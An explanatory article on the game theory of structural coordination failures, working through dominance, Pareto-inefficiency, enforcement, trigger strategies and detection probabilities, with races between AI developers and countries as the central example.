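# When a coordination failure is structural: dominance, externalities, Pareto-inefficiency and enforcement difficulty, with AI development as the central case

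## What is a structural coordination failure?

A coordination failure occurs when several parties end up with a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. For example, fishing fleets empty a sea that could have fed every crew for generations, and states buy weapons whose effects cancel out. The development of artificial intelligence (AI) may be another case, since leading researchers warn of grave dangers while development keeps accelerating. Some of these failures end once people talk, draft rules and pay for inspectors. Failures that persist despite these efforts are structural. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms for telling the two kinds apart.

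### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, work on the same powerful and risky technology. Each can hold back, so that safety work keeps up, or race ahead. Game theorists call the developers players, holding back cooperating, and racing ahead defecting. "Defecting" here means seeking one's own advantage, whether or not that breaks a promise. The table gives illustrative payoffs, numbers for how good each result is for each player, with A's payoff first.

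| | B cooperates (holds back) | B defects (races) |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates (holds back)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects (races)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If one developer races and the other holds back, the first takes the lead and gets 5, and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, neither gains a lead, both face the danger, and each gets 1.

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, a property called dominance, and the same is true for B.

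When A switches from restraint to racing, B's payoff also changes, falling from 3 to 0 if B is holding back and from 5 to 1 if B is racing. An effect of one player's choice on the payoffs of others is called an externality. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) calls the effect on the chooser's own payoff the internality. In the table, A's internality from racing is a gain of 2 if B holds back and 1 if B races, while the externality is a loss to B of 3 or 4, respectively. Schelling characterised this kind of game as one in which the externality is opposite in sign to the internality and larger.

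A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. The outcome where only one developer races is not an equilibrium either, because the other could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, because a developer that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0. Each developer therefore gets 1, while mutual restraint would give each of them 3.

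Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient when another available outcome would be better for someone and worse for no one. Mutual racing is the only Pareto-inefficient outcome of the four in the table, because moving away from any of the other three would make someone worse off.

The four payoffs are usually labelled T for temptation (defecting alone, 5), R for reward (mutual cooperation, 3), P for punishment (mutual defection, 1) and S for the sucker's payoff (cooperating alone, 0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Defection is dominant because T > R and P > S, and mutual defection is inefficient because R > P. In a single round, only the order of the payoffs matters. If T were 500 instead of 5, defecting would still be the dominant choice for both players. The sizes start to matter when the same players meet repeatedly and can respond to a defection in later rounds.

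### Two failures under one name

The game changes if racing alone yields 2 instead of 5, perhaps because a technology rushed out by one developer also endangers that developer. A then does best to hold back if B holds back (3 against 2) and to race if B races (1 against 0). Racing is no longer dominant, and there are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. This is an assurance game, also known as the Stag Hunt or the trust dilemma. The players can still end up with 1 each if each expects the other to race.

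Economists often mean this second situation by "coordination failure." *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) traces it to strategic complementarities, in which one agent's best choice depends positively on the others' choices. Several equilibria can then exist, and often everyone would rank them in the same order. An economy can become "stuck" at the worse one, as Cooper puts it in a related working paper, even though each agent is making the best choice given what the others do.

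In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the players have no better equilibrium to reach. Schelling thought this difference more important than the details of any payoff table. If the improved set of choices is self-enforcing once people confidently expect it, communication may be enough. Where a bad habit has already taken hold, they need an organised switch, as when a country changes which side of the road it drives on. If the improved choices are not an equilibrium, people need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way to make each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. Reassurance alone does not help them. In the first table, a developer gains 2 by racing if it fully trusts its rival to hold back, but only 1 if it expects its rival to race.

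Real cases are harder to classify than payoff tables. Schelling's title example comes from a 1969 *Newsweek* report on why professional hockey players went without helmets after one of them, Teddy Green, suffered a severe head injury. Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage, which sounds like dominance. One player said he went without because the others did, which sounds more like an assurance game. He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. A league rule solves the problem in either case. Persuasion might work on the player who was waiting for the others, but it would probably fail with players who wanted the advantage.

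The same doubt applies to weapons. Schelling observed that a person may prefer to be armed if everybody else is and unarmed if nobody is, and he asked whether nations with nuclear weapons might be in that position. He added that visibility can change the payoffs, because the risks of carrying a weapon depend on whether others can see it. What players can observe may therefore partly determine which game they are in.

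### The five conditions and their origins

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper last revised in November 2026, gathers these ideas into a checklist and applies it to long working hours and to the governance of AI. It has five conditions:

1. Several independent actors each control their own choice, and none of them can solve the problem alone.
2. Each actor chooses between cooperating and defecting, and one actor's defection harms the others.
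3. Defection is dominant: it pays each actor more whatever the others do.
4. Universal defection is Pareto-inefficient: every actor would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected.
5. Agreements are difficult to enforce, because no authority stands over the actors, because they cannot verify one another's conduct, because monitoring would cost more than coordination is worth, or because their promises are not credible.

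The first two conditions describe the setting. The third and fourth determine what happens in a single round, and the fifth affects whether an agreement could change that outcome. The fourth condition only compares payoffs, so it can hold even among actors who have never noticed that they would all gain from restraint.

Dasdan presents the list as a synthesis, and most of its parts are decades old. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) disputed the common assumption that a group with a shared interest will act on it. He argued that in a large group of rational, self-interested people, nobody will contribute to the common aim unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. This holds even if the members agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. Members of a small group may act voluntarily, but they usually do less than would be best for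 the group as a whole. This qualification is relevant to any race with only a few entrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the strategic structure of Olson's argument as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

The best-known illustration is the shared pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives a numerical example. Ten herders each keep one 1,000-pound bull on a pasture. If one of them adds an eleventh bull, the weight of each bull falls to 900 pounds. That herder now has 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, but the other nine lose 100 pounds each, so the village as a whole loses 100 pounds. If the others' total loss had been smaller than the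 herder's gain, the extra bull would have made the village richer.

Dawes compared Hardin's pasture with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who serve the public by pursuing their own profit. The two examples are consistent because the externalities are harmful on the pasture and beneficial in the market. So neither competition nor a race proves that a dilemma exists.

Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma from two players to many and identified a new quantity, the size of the smallest coalition whose members gain by holding back even though everyone else carries on. One of his examples is a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. Owners with one vessel each might agree to operate only a third of the time. If 90 of 100 owners sign, they put 30 vessels in the harbour at any moment, which leaves room for the ten who refuse. If newcomers raise the total to 120 owners, the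 agreement works only if all of them sign, because a third of 120 is already 40.

The third and fourth conditions come in their present form from Dawes, who defined a social dilemma by those two properties alone. His definition is practical because it compares each player's payoffs only with one another, so nobody has to weigh one party's profit against another's bad air. For the fifth condition, Dasdan draws on international relations, where Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states can keep arming even though they all prefer peace, because no power above them makes their commitments credible.

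### Structural and merely hard

Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", and the payoffs in the first table show how it would work. If an authority imposes a 3-point fine on any developer that races, racing alone yields 2 instead of 5, and mutual racing yields −2 instead of 1. Restraint still yields 3 against a restrained rival and 0 against a racing one, so it is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears.

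Dawes pointed out, however, that an authority that rewards cooperation or polices defection takes resources, so society ends up with less than if everyone had cooperated freely. If inspection reduces each developer's payoff by half a point, each ends up with 2.5, compared with 3 under free cooperation and 1 under mutual racing. A failure of this sort is merely hard, because some available arrangement can cure it with effort, money or time. Dawes also allowed that a cure could take more than cooperation is worth. In the table, that happens when it takes more than 2 points from each developer, which is the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing.

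Suppose instead that no authority has power over both developers, that neither can tell whether the other is racing in secret, and that breaking a promise carries no penalty. The fine then cannot be enforced, and the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0. A coordination failure is structural when no arrangement in a stated class can fix it while incentives, information and institutions stay as they are. The class has to be stated because a treaty with inspectors might stop a race that no voluntary pledge could. Nobody can check a claim that a failure is structural without knowing which remedies have been ruled out. A structural failure need not be permanent, since incentives, information and institutions can all change.

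Dasdan's own term, "structural tragedy", requires less than this. It applies when universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, everyone would prefer universal cooperation, and there are obstacles to enforcement. Dasdan treats it as a separate question whether those obstacles defeat every arrangement of a given kind. For AI, that they do is a hypothesis. A situation can therefore meet all five conditions and still be hard rather than impossible to solve. A village pasture is an example, if the villagers can watch one another's herds and agree on penalties. The exact test depends on measurable things, such as how likely the players are to notice a breach and how much they care about the future.

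Where effort should go depends on whether a coordination failure is structural or merely hard to resolve. If enforcement is difficult but possible, Dasdan expects that enough investment in institutions, such as more inspectors, better-funded agencies and longer negotiations, can bring about coordination. If enforcement is impossible with existing means, Dasdan expects coordination to require a change in the structure itself, such as a new verification technology or a new authority. Both expectations are conjectures. People who mistake a structural failure for a merely hard one may spend years on pledges that leave every incentive unchanged, while people who make the opposite mistake may give up on a race that ordinary inspection could have ended. A third mistake is to build an enforcement regime for players who needed only a credible sign that the others would hold back. For AI, Dasdan rates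 the obstacles to enforcement at the most severe of four grades, but concedes that the dominance of racing is "argued, not derived" and that the problem may turn out to be one of assurance.

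## Which conditions make everyone defect in a single round?

In a single round, two of the five conditions are enough to produce a coordination failure. If defection is dominant for every player, universal defection is the only equilibrium. If every player also prefers universal cooperation to universal defection, that equilibrium leaves them all worse off than cooperating would. Dasdan proves this for any number of players, even if they differ in size and in what they stand to gain.

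### The proof

In a game from Dawes, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip at the same moment. A blue chip, which represents cooperating, earns its holder $1. A red chip, which represents defecting, earns its holder $3 but also costs each of the three players, including the holder, a $1 fine.

| Players showing blue | Each blue player gets | Each red player gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 | – |
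| 2 | $0 | $2 |
| 1 | −$1 | $1 |
| 0 | – | $0 |

A player who changes from blue to red collects $2 more and pays $1 more in fines. That player gains $1 overall whatever the other two show, so red is dominant.

If all three players show red, any one of them who switched to blue would fall from $0 to −$1. Nobody has a reason to switch, so universal defection is an equilibrium. The same is true of any game in which defection is dominant, because defecting is then each player's best choice even when all the others defect.

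Every other outcome includes at least one cooperator. By dominance, that player would gain by defecting, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. This argument rules out seven of the eight possible combinations of chips, and with ten players it rules out 1,023 of 1,024. A player who cooperates at random some of the time also does worse than one who always defects, because defection gives a higher payoff against every combination of the others' choices and therefore a higher average payoff against any mixture of them.

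All three players get $0 if they all show red and $1 if they all show blue. The theorem assumes this Pareto-inefficiency and does not derive it.

Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, so better information about the others would not change anyone's choice. But defection must yield a strictly higher payoff. If racing alone in the two-developer game yielded exactly 3, the same as mutual restraint, neither developer would gain by abandoning restraint, and mutual restraint would be a second equilibrium.

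### Taking the conditions away

In *From Tragedy to Win-win*, Bruns (2018) ranks the four payoffs of a two-player game and shows how swapping adjacent ranks changes the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the order from best to worst is temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. Each of the three swaps produces a different game.

Swapping the top two removes dominance and produces the assurance game. In the developers' case, racing alone now pays 2 instead of 5.

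| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer's expectations about the other determine which equilibrium results. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when p is above one half. This threshold rises if the payoff from holding back alone is worse. If it is −2 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will hold back. Two developers could therefore agree on which equilibrium is better and still both race, because neither is sure enough of the other.

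Bank runs have this form. A depositor does best to withdraw if the others withdraw and to stay if they stay. Dasdan at first listed bank runs among the cases that meet all five conditions, but noted in the revised paper that the standard model, by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, also has an equilibrium without a run. Deposit insurance removes the equilibrium with a run, up to the insured limit, because an insured depositor no longer gains by joining one.

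Swapping the bottom two payoffs also removes dominance. Mutual racing becomes the worst outcome for both developers, so each would rather hold back than race against a rival who is racing. This is Chicken, the game where two drivers steer at each other until one swerves. It has two equilibria in which one developer races and the other holds back, but mutual racing is not an equilibrium.

If the two middle payoffs, reward and punishment, swap ranks, defection still dominates but mutual defection is no longer Pareto-inefficient. This is the case when temptation is worth 4, punishment 3, reward 2 and the sucker's payoff 1.

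| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the game Bruns lists as Deadlock, each developer races whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both prefer the race to mutual restraint. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell the two games apart, since everyone races in both. A treaty that effectively limited racing would raise each developer's payoff from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but lower it from 3 to 2 in Deadlock.

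Enforcement difficulty differs from the other conditions because it does not appear in the payoffs of a single round. It affects whether anyone can change those payoffs and whether players who meet repeatedly can punish one another. The 3-point fine that ended the original dilemma was larger than necessary. A developer gains at most 2 points by racing, so any fine above 2 is enough, as the next table shows for a fine of 2.5.

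| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |

Holding back is now dominant, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. With a smaller fine of 1.5, a developer still gains by racing if its rival holds back (3.5 instead of 3), but loses by racing if its rival races too (−0.5 instead of 0). The game is then Chicken, which has two stable outcomes. In each, one developer races and pays the fine while the other holds back and gets nothing.

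Bruns suggests that sanctions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Whether a moderate fine does so depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the four payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer would gain only 1 by racing against a restrained rival and 2 by racing against one that also raced. The same fine of 1.5 would produce an assurance game, in which the two developers would still have to trust each other.

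The proof relies on the players having only two choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions with a third, staying out, which gives both players something between the punishment and reward payoffs. If staying out gave each developer 2 in the original developers' game, mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium, because either developer would rather leave than get 1. But this version doesn't fit most races, because a developer that leaves usually gives its rival the lead, just as it would by holding back alone.

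### Why harm to others is not a separate condition

Dasdan's checklist includes a harmful externality as a separate condition, and Schelling's definition of the many-player prisoner's dilemma also lists it separately from dominance. But dominance and Pareto-inefficiency together already imply it. By dominance, a player gets more by defecting while the others cooperate than by cooperating with them. By Pareto-inefficiency, it gets more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. A defector is therefore better off when the others all cooperate than when they all defect, so the others' defection hurts it. In the original game, a player gets 5 for defecting alone, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Defection hurts a cooperator too, since it gets 3 if the other player cooperates and 0 if the other defects.

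With two players, this means that each player's defection always harms the other. With three or more, it means only that the others' defections together harm a player, and one additional defector might still help someone. Schelling's stricter definition requires that a player always be better off the more of the others cooperate, whichever choice that player makes.

A harmful externality can exist without a dilemma. In Deadlock, one developer's racing lowers the other's payoff by 1 point whatever the other does. But it raises the racer's own payoff by 2 points, so each developer is 1 point better off when both race than when neither does.

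A simple model shows how much harm a dilemma takes. Each of n players can earn b by defecting. Each defection does total harm h, which all n players share equally, the defector included. A player who defects earns b and suffers h/n from its own act, however many others defect. Defection is therefore dominant exactly when b is greater than h/n. If everyone defects, each player earns b and bears one share of the harm from each of n defections, which comes to h. Universal defection is worse for everyone than universal cooperation, which pays 0, exactly when b is less than h. The dilemma exists when both hold:

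h/n < b < h

The table applies this to b = 3 and h = 10.

| Players | Defector's share of its own harm | Net gain from defecting | Each player's payoff in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −7 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | −7 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | −7 |

With two players, both cooperate out of self-interest, because each would bear half of the damage it did, and that 5 is more than the 3 it could earn by defecting. Everyone defects once there are four or more players. With five, for example, each bears only a fifth of the damage it does, so all of them defect and each ends up with −7. If b were 12, everyone would defect in a group of any size, but each would finish with 2, so nobody would regret it.

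Dawes's examples fit the same formula. In the chip game, a red chip brings a player $2 more than a blue one, which is more than the player's own $1 share of the harm but less than the $3 total harm to the three players. On the pasture with ten herders, an eleventh bull brings its owner 900 pounds, which is more than the owner's 100-pound share of the harm but less than the total harm of 1,000 pounds.

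In this model, restraint can also be worthwhile for a group when some players defect. If two of the five players hold back and three defect, the two get −6 each, which is better than the −7 each would get if everyone defected. In Schelling's terms, two is the smallest coalition that gains by holding back on its own. The three defectors get −3 each, and either member of the pair could raise its payoff to −5 by defecting, so the coalition would not hold together in a single round without some binding arrangement.

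Adding players increases the temptation to defect here because the total harm from a defection stays the same while the defector's share of it shrinks. If each defection instead did a fixed amount of harm to every player, the defector would bear the same harm in a group of any size, so adding players would not change the temptation. The first version of Dasdan's paper stated that the incentive to defect grows with the number of players. The revised version correctly makes this depend on the payoffs.

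### The claim that Dasdan withdrew

In December 2025 Dasdan argued that the five conditions are both sufficient and necessary, meaning that a coordination failure of this kind could not occur if any one of them was missing. Dasdan removed each condition in turn and tried to show that the failure disappeared. For dominance, Dasdan observed that if defection is not always the better choice, cooperation may be the best response to cooperation, so there may be a second equilibrium. This does not prove that dominance is necessary, which would require showing that universal defection stops being the only equilibrium whenever dominance fails.

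In the revised version, Dasdan gives a counterexample with unequal players and withdraws the claim. Dominance and Pareto-inefficiency are still sufficient for any players, but they are necessary only when the players are identical. For two identical players, they amount to the prisoner's dilemma ordering, T > R > P > S.

Players are identical in this sense if they face the same payoffs, which depend only on a player's own choice and how many others cooperate. Among identical players, universal defection can be the only equilibrium only if defecting is dominant. The proof is by induction, adding one defector at a time. With three identical developers, it starts by assuming that universal racing is the only equilibrium.

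1. All three hold back. This is not an equilibrium, so some developer gains by racing when both others hold back. Because the developers are identical, this is true of each of them.
2. One developer races. It does not want to turn back, since it would lose what it has just gained. But this outcome is not an equilibrium either, so one of the two restrained developers must gain by switching. Racing therefore also pays when one rival races and the other holds back.
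3. Two developers race. Each has one racing rival and one restrained rival, and step 2 has shown that racing pays in that position, so neither turns back. The outcome is still not an equilibrium, so the last developer must gain by racing too.

A developer thus does better by racing whether two, one or none of its rivals hold back, so racing is its dominant strategy. With more players, the same step repeats until no cooperator is left. Schelling draws the payoffs of cooperating and defecting as two curves over the number of other players who cooperate. Dominance means that the curves do not cross, and the induction shows that they cannot cross if universal defection is the only equilibrium.

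Each step relies on the fact that what benefits one player would benefit any other in the same position. This no longer holds when the players are unequal, and a single player for whom defection is dominant can be enough to make the others defect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-player version called a "common knowledge PD". One player always gains by defecting. The other would rather cooperate with a cooperator, but it knows that its partner will defect, so it defects too.

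That reasoning requires more of the players than the original proof does. The second player has to know its partner's payoffs and trust its partner to act on them. If it wrongly believed that its partner would cooperate, it would cooperate too.

### Two firms and the working week

Dasdan gives an example with two firms from a model of working hours. The model addresses why rising productivity has not brought the fifteen-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 for the end of the century. When productivity rises in the model, each firm can either restrain itself, producing as much as before in fewer hours, or expand, keeping its hours and producing more. The firms share a fixed total revenue in proportion to their output. Longer hours cost a firm more in energy and equipment, but its wage bill is the same under both choices and so doesn't affect the comparison.

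In the example, productivity doubles. Market revenue is 100, and the large firm starts with three quarters of total output. Running at the old hours costs the large firm 25 and the small firm 12.5. Restraint halves each firm's cost. The table gives each firm's revenue minus its cost, with the large firm first.

| | Small firm restrains | Small firm expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Large firm restrains** | 62.5, 18.75 | 47.5, 27.5 |
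| **Large firm expands** | 60.7, 8.0 | 50, 12.5 |

The small firm does better by expanding whatever the large firm does. It gets 27.5 instead of 18.75 if the large firm restrains, and 12.5 instead of 8.0 if the large firm expands. The large firm has no dominant choice. If the small firm restrains, the large firm does better by restraining too, with 62.5 instead of 60.7. Doubling its output would raise its market share only from 75% to about 86%, adding 10.7 in revenue and 12.5 in costs. If the small firm expands, the large firm's share drops to 60% unless it expands too. Expanding then recovers 15 in revenue for the same 12.5 in costs.

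The small firm will expand in any case, so the large firm expands too. Expansion by both is the only equilibrium, even though the large firm would have been content with restraint. Compared with restraint by both, the large firm loses 12.5 and the small firm loses 6.25.

Under Dasdan's general formulas, the result depends on the running cost. If the old hours cost the large firm less than about 21.4, and the small firm's cost stays at half that amount, expansion is dominant for both. Between about 21.4 and 30, universal expansion is still the only equilibrium, but expansion is no longer dominant for the large firm. Above 30, the large firm would save more by restraint than it would lose in revenue, even if its rival expands, so universal expansion is no longer an equilibrium.

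Market structure also affects whether every firm expands. Suppose all firms produce the same output per hour and productivity rises by half. If hourly running costs at the old hours total 20% of the industry's revenue, the only equilibrium is for every firm to expand, as long as no firm holds more than roughly 86% of the market. If those costs total 80% of revenue, the limit falls to about 27%.

The model leaves out the buyers. With revenue fixed at 100, universal expansion doubles total output and halves the price, so buyers get twice as much for their money. Universal restraint is better for the firms, which save on running costs, and for their workers, who gain leisure at the same pay. But it would make buyers worse off, so it is not an improvement for everyone if buyers are counted. Dasdan limits the conclusion to the modelled firms and workers and does not infer a loss to society.

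Fixed revenue and fixed pay are strong assumptions as well. When output doubles and prices fall, total revenue may rise or fall, depending on how much extra people buy. If it rose enough, the firms could be better off if they all expanded, and the game would be closer to Deadlock. Cheaper goods could also compensate workers for some of the leisure they give up. The model therefore shows how competition could keep hours long among firms that would all gain by shortening them, but it cannot establish that this is why Keynes's fifteen-hour week never arrived.

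## When can repeated dealings sustain cooperation?

If defection is dominant and rivals meet only once, everyone defects, even though all would gain from cooperating. But most rivals meet more than once. Two developers that choose between restraint and racing every year can each make next year's restraint depend on what the other did this year. A developer that races alone gains 2 points that year (5 instead of 3), but it may then lose 2 points in every later year (1 instead of 3) because its rival races too.

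### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew by the 1950s that threats of this kind can support cooperation. The result is called the folk theorem because it circulated for years before anyone published it. A player's minimum payoff is the lowest that the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible. In the developers' game this minimum is 1, because a developer that races gets at least 1 whatever its rival does. According to the theorem, any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than its minimum can arise in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, provided the players care enough about the future.

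Early versions of the folk theorem either relied on threats that players might not want to carry out or assumed that players care about the distant future as much as the present. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved the theorem for players who discount the future and carry out a threat only if doing so is in their interest at the time. Their result always holds for two players, but requires an extra condition for three or more.

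The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely. In the developers' game, patient players could settle on 3 each, or on a lopsided deal in which one averages 4 and the other 1.5. Racing in every round also remains an equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't specify how patient the players must be.

### How much patience a threat requires

Dasdan answers this question for the simplest threat, called a trigger. Everyone cooperates until an alarm reveals a defection, and from then on everyone defects forever. The calculation uses the discount factor δ, the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 one round away and as 8.1 two rounds away. The weights of all later rounds add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 here. δ is lower when a player fears that the relationship will end. If a developer would otherwise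 give the next round full weight but sees a one-in-five chance that it won't happen, its δ is 0.8.

Suppose one developer considers racing in secret for a single round.

1. It gains T − R now, which is 5 − 3 = 2.
2. With probability ψ, its rival notices before the next round. Both then race forever, and the developer loses R − P = 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. Counted from today, that loss is 2 × δ/(1 − δ).
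3. The secret race does not pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss: T − R ≤ ψ × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

Dividing both sides by R − P leaves the temptation ratio τ on the left, which is the gain from defecting alone divided by the gain from universal cooperation over universal defection:

τ ≤ ψδ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ τ/(τ + ψ)

We only need to check whether a developer would gain from a single breach. A developer that escapes notice faces the same choice again, so if it would not gain from one breach, it would not gain from a series of them. The threat also remains credible once the alarm has sounded, because a developer that held back alone would reduce its payoff from 1 to 0.

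In the developers' game τ is 2/2 = 1, so δ must be at least 0.5 if detection is certain, 0.83 if a breach has a 20% chance of detection, and 0.95 if the chance is 5%. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI, used payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, which give a τ of 7/13. Both players always saw what the other had done, so the required δ was 0.35. The experiment set δ at 0.8, so the trigger would have worked even if a player had noticed only about 14% of defections.

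Dasdan also proves that in a game like this one, if the threat of permanent racing cannot sustain cooperation, no other scheme can, as long as the players respond only to what everyone can observe. A developer that races in every round is sure of a payoff of at least 1 per round, so no punishment within the game can be worse than permanent racing.

This applies only to permanent, full cooperation. Suppose the two developers take turns, one racing while the other holds back, with certain detection and the same trigger. The developer whose turn it is to hold back gets 0 now and 5 in the next round. If it races instead, it gets 1 in this and every later round. Holding back is better once δ exceeds 0.25, so taking turns can work when the developers are too impatient for joint restraint. Both then do better than in an endless race.

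Harsher punishments could also lower the requirement. If other players could cut a proven defector off from something it needs, leaving it with −1 in every later round instead of 1, a δ of one third would be enough if defection were always detected. Dasdan's condition leaves out such outside sanctions, and Dasdan has no measurements of δ or ψ for AI development.

### How the five conditions interact

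A larger common loss makes a coordination failure worse, but it also strengthens the threat of a return to mutual racing. If a danger that arises only when both developers race lowers each one's payoff for mutual racing from 1 to −3, and a developer that holds back alone gets −4, each has 6 points to lose instead of 2. The temptation is still 2, so τ falls to one third. Dasdan's severity index rates a case as worse when the common loss is larger, although Dasdan concedes that a larger loss can make cooperation easier to sustain.

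Adding players can have the opposite effect. In Dasdan's model of working hours, suppose that productivity rises by half and that hourly running costs at the old hours are a fifth of the industry's revenue. If the firms are identical, τ is 2 with two firms, about 5.4 with ten, and approaches 6.5 as the number of firms grows. The trigger must also deter every player, so full cooperation depends on whether it deters the most tempted or least patient one.

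The table shows the discount factor that each situation requires.

| | Certain detection | 20% chance | 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' game (τ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Larger common loss (τ = 1/3) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Ten identical firms (τ ≈ 5.4) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Cooperation can therefore fail even between patient developers if breaches are hard to detect. If two developers each have a δ of 0.9, the trigger strategy deters a breach as long as the chance of detecting it is at least 11%. If the chance is lower, each developer gains by racing in secret.

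Slow detection has a similar effect. If a developer is certain to be caught, but only after racing alone for five rounds, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.87. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude that when two AI firms can hide their progress, they can sustain joint restraint at intermediate levels of risk only if each sees the other's progress soon enough.

### False alarms

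Dasdan's alarm never sounds when everyone has cooperated, but real evidence is often ambiguous. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), the classic treatment of this problem, models a cartel whose firms see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold too much, or only that demand was weak. To deter cheating, the firms switch to competitive output for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a set level, then return to restraint. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even though no firm cheats. The cartel cannot excuse a low price, because members would then start to cheat.

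The same problem arises in the developers' game. Suppose an alarm sounds in 20% of rounds in which one developer cheats. If it also sounds in 5% of rounds in which nobody cheats, the δ required for a permanent trigger rises from 0.83 to 0.91. If it sounds in 10% of those honest rounds, no amount of patience is enough.

Even where permanent punishment still deters cheating, it is wasteful. With a δ of 0.99 and a 5% rate of false alarms, the first mistake ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average, and each developer's discounted average payoff is 1.34 per round. An 11-round punishment still deters cheating and raises that payoff to 2.32. Shorter punishments therefore help when evidence is poor, but they also weaken deterrence. With perfect evidence, a two-round punishment deters cheating in the developers' game only if δ is at least 0.62, compared with 0.5 for a permanent one.

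### When one breakout ends the game

The trigger works only if there are later rounds in which to punish. If both developers know which round is the last, they will race in it, since no punishment can follow. They will then race in the second-last round too, because a breach there can't change what happens in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that cooperation can still survive through most of a long game if players see a slight chance that their rival will punish a breach even when doing so is against its own interest.

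Cooperation is harder to sustain if one successful breakout wins the race permanently. Suppose a developer that races alone gets 5 in that round, and 5 in every later round if its rival doesn't detect the breakout in time. If the rival does, both race and each gets 1 per round from then on. A very patient developer would compare 3 per round from restraint with an average of 5 − 4ψ from a breakout, where ψ is the chance of detection. Restraint is better only if ψ is at least 0.5. For a less patient developer with discount factor δ, ψδ must be at least 0.5, so the chance of detection must be higher.

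In the ordinary repeated game, enough patience can make up for any chance of detection above zero, but here it cannot. With a 20% chance of detection, even a developer that cares about the future almost as much as the present expects a payoff of about 4.2 per round from a breakout.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between two countries on this assumption. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 in an open race. A 32% chance of timely detection makes a breakout unattractive, but a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. An agreement can therefore deter a rival that behaves as Gan assumes, but it offers little protection against one that is more reckless or more optimistic.

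Overtaking a rival may not be final, however. In one of Gan's simulations, the country that is behind advances secretly while the leader pauses for 36 months. It passes the point where the leader stopped, but its research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. If the first to reach that level wins, the breach has not decided the race, and the leader can still respond.

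### Threats that would hurt whoever carries them out

A country that punishes a breach by racing again may also endanger itself. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two would split equally in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A country that restarts after discovering a breach has a 60% chance of receiving 3, so its expected payoff is 1.0 after the reduction. If it keeps waiting, it has an 80% chance of receiving 1, and its expected payoff is 0.6. Restarting is better, so its rival should believe the threat to restart.

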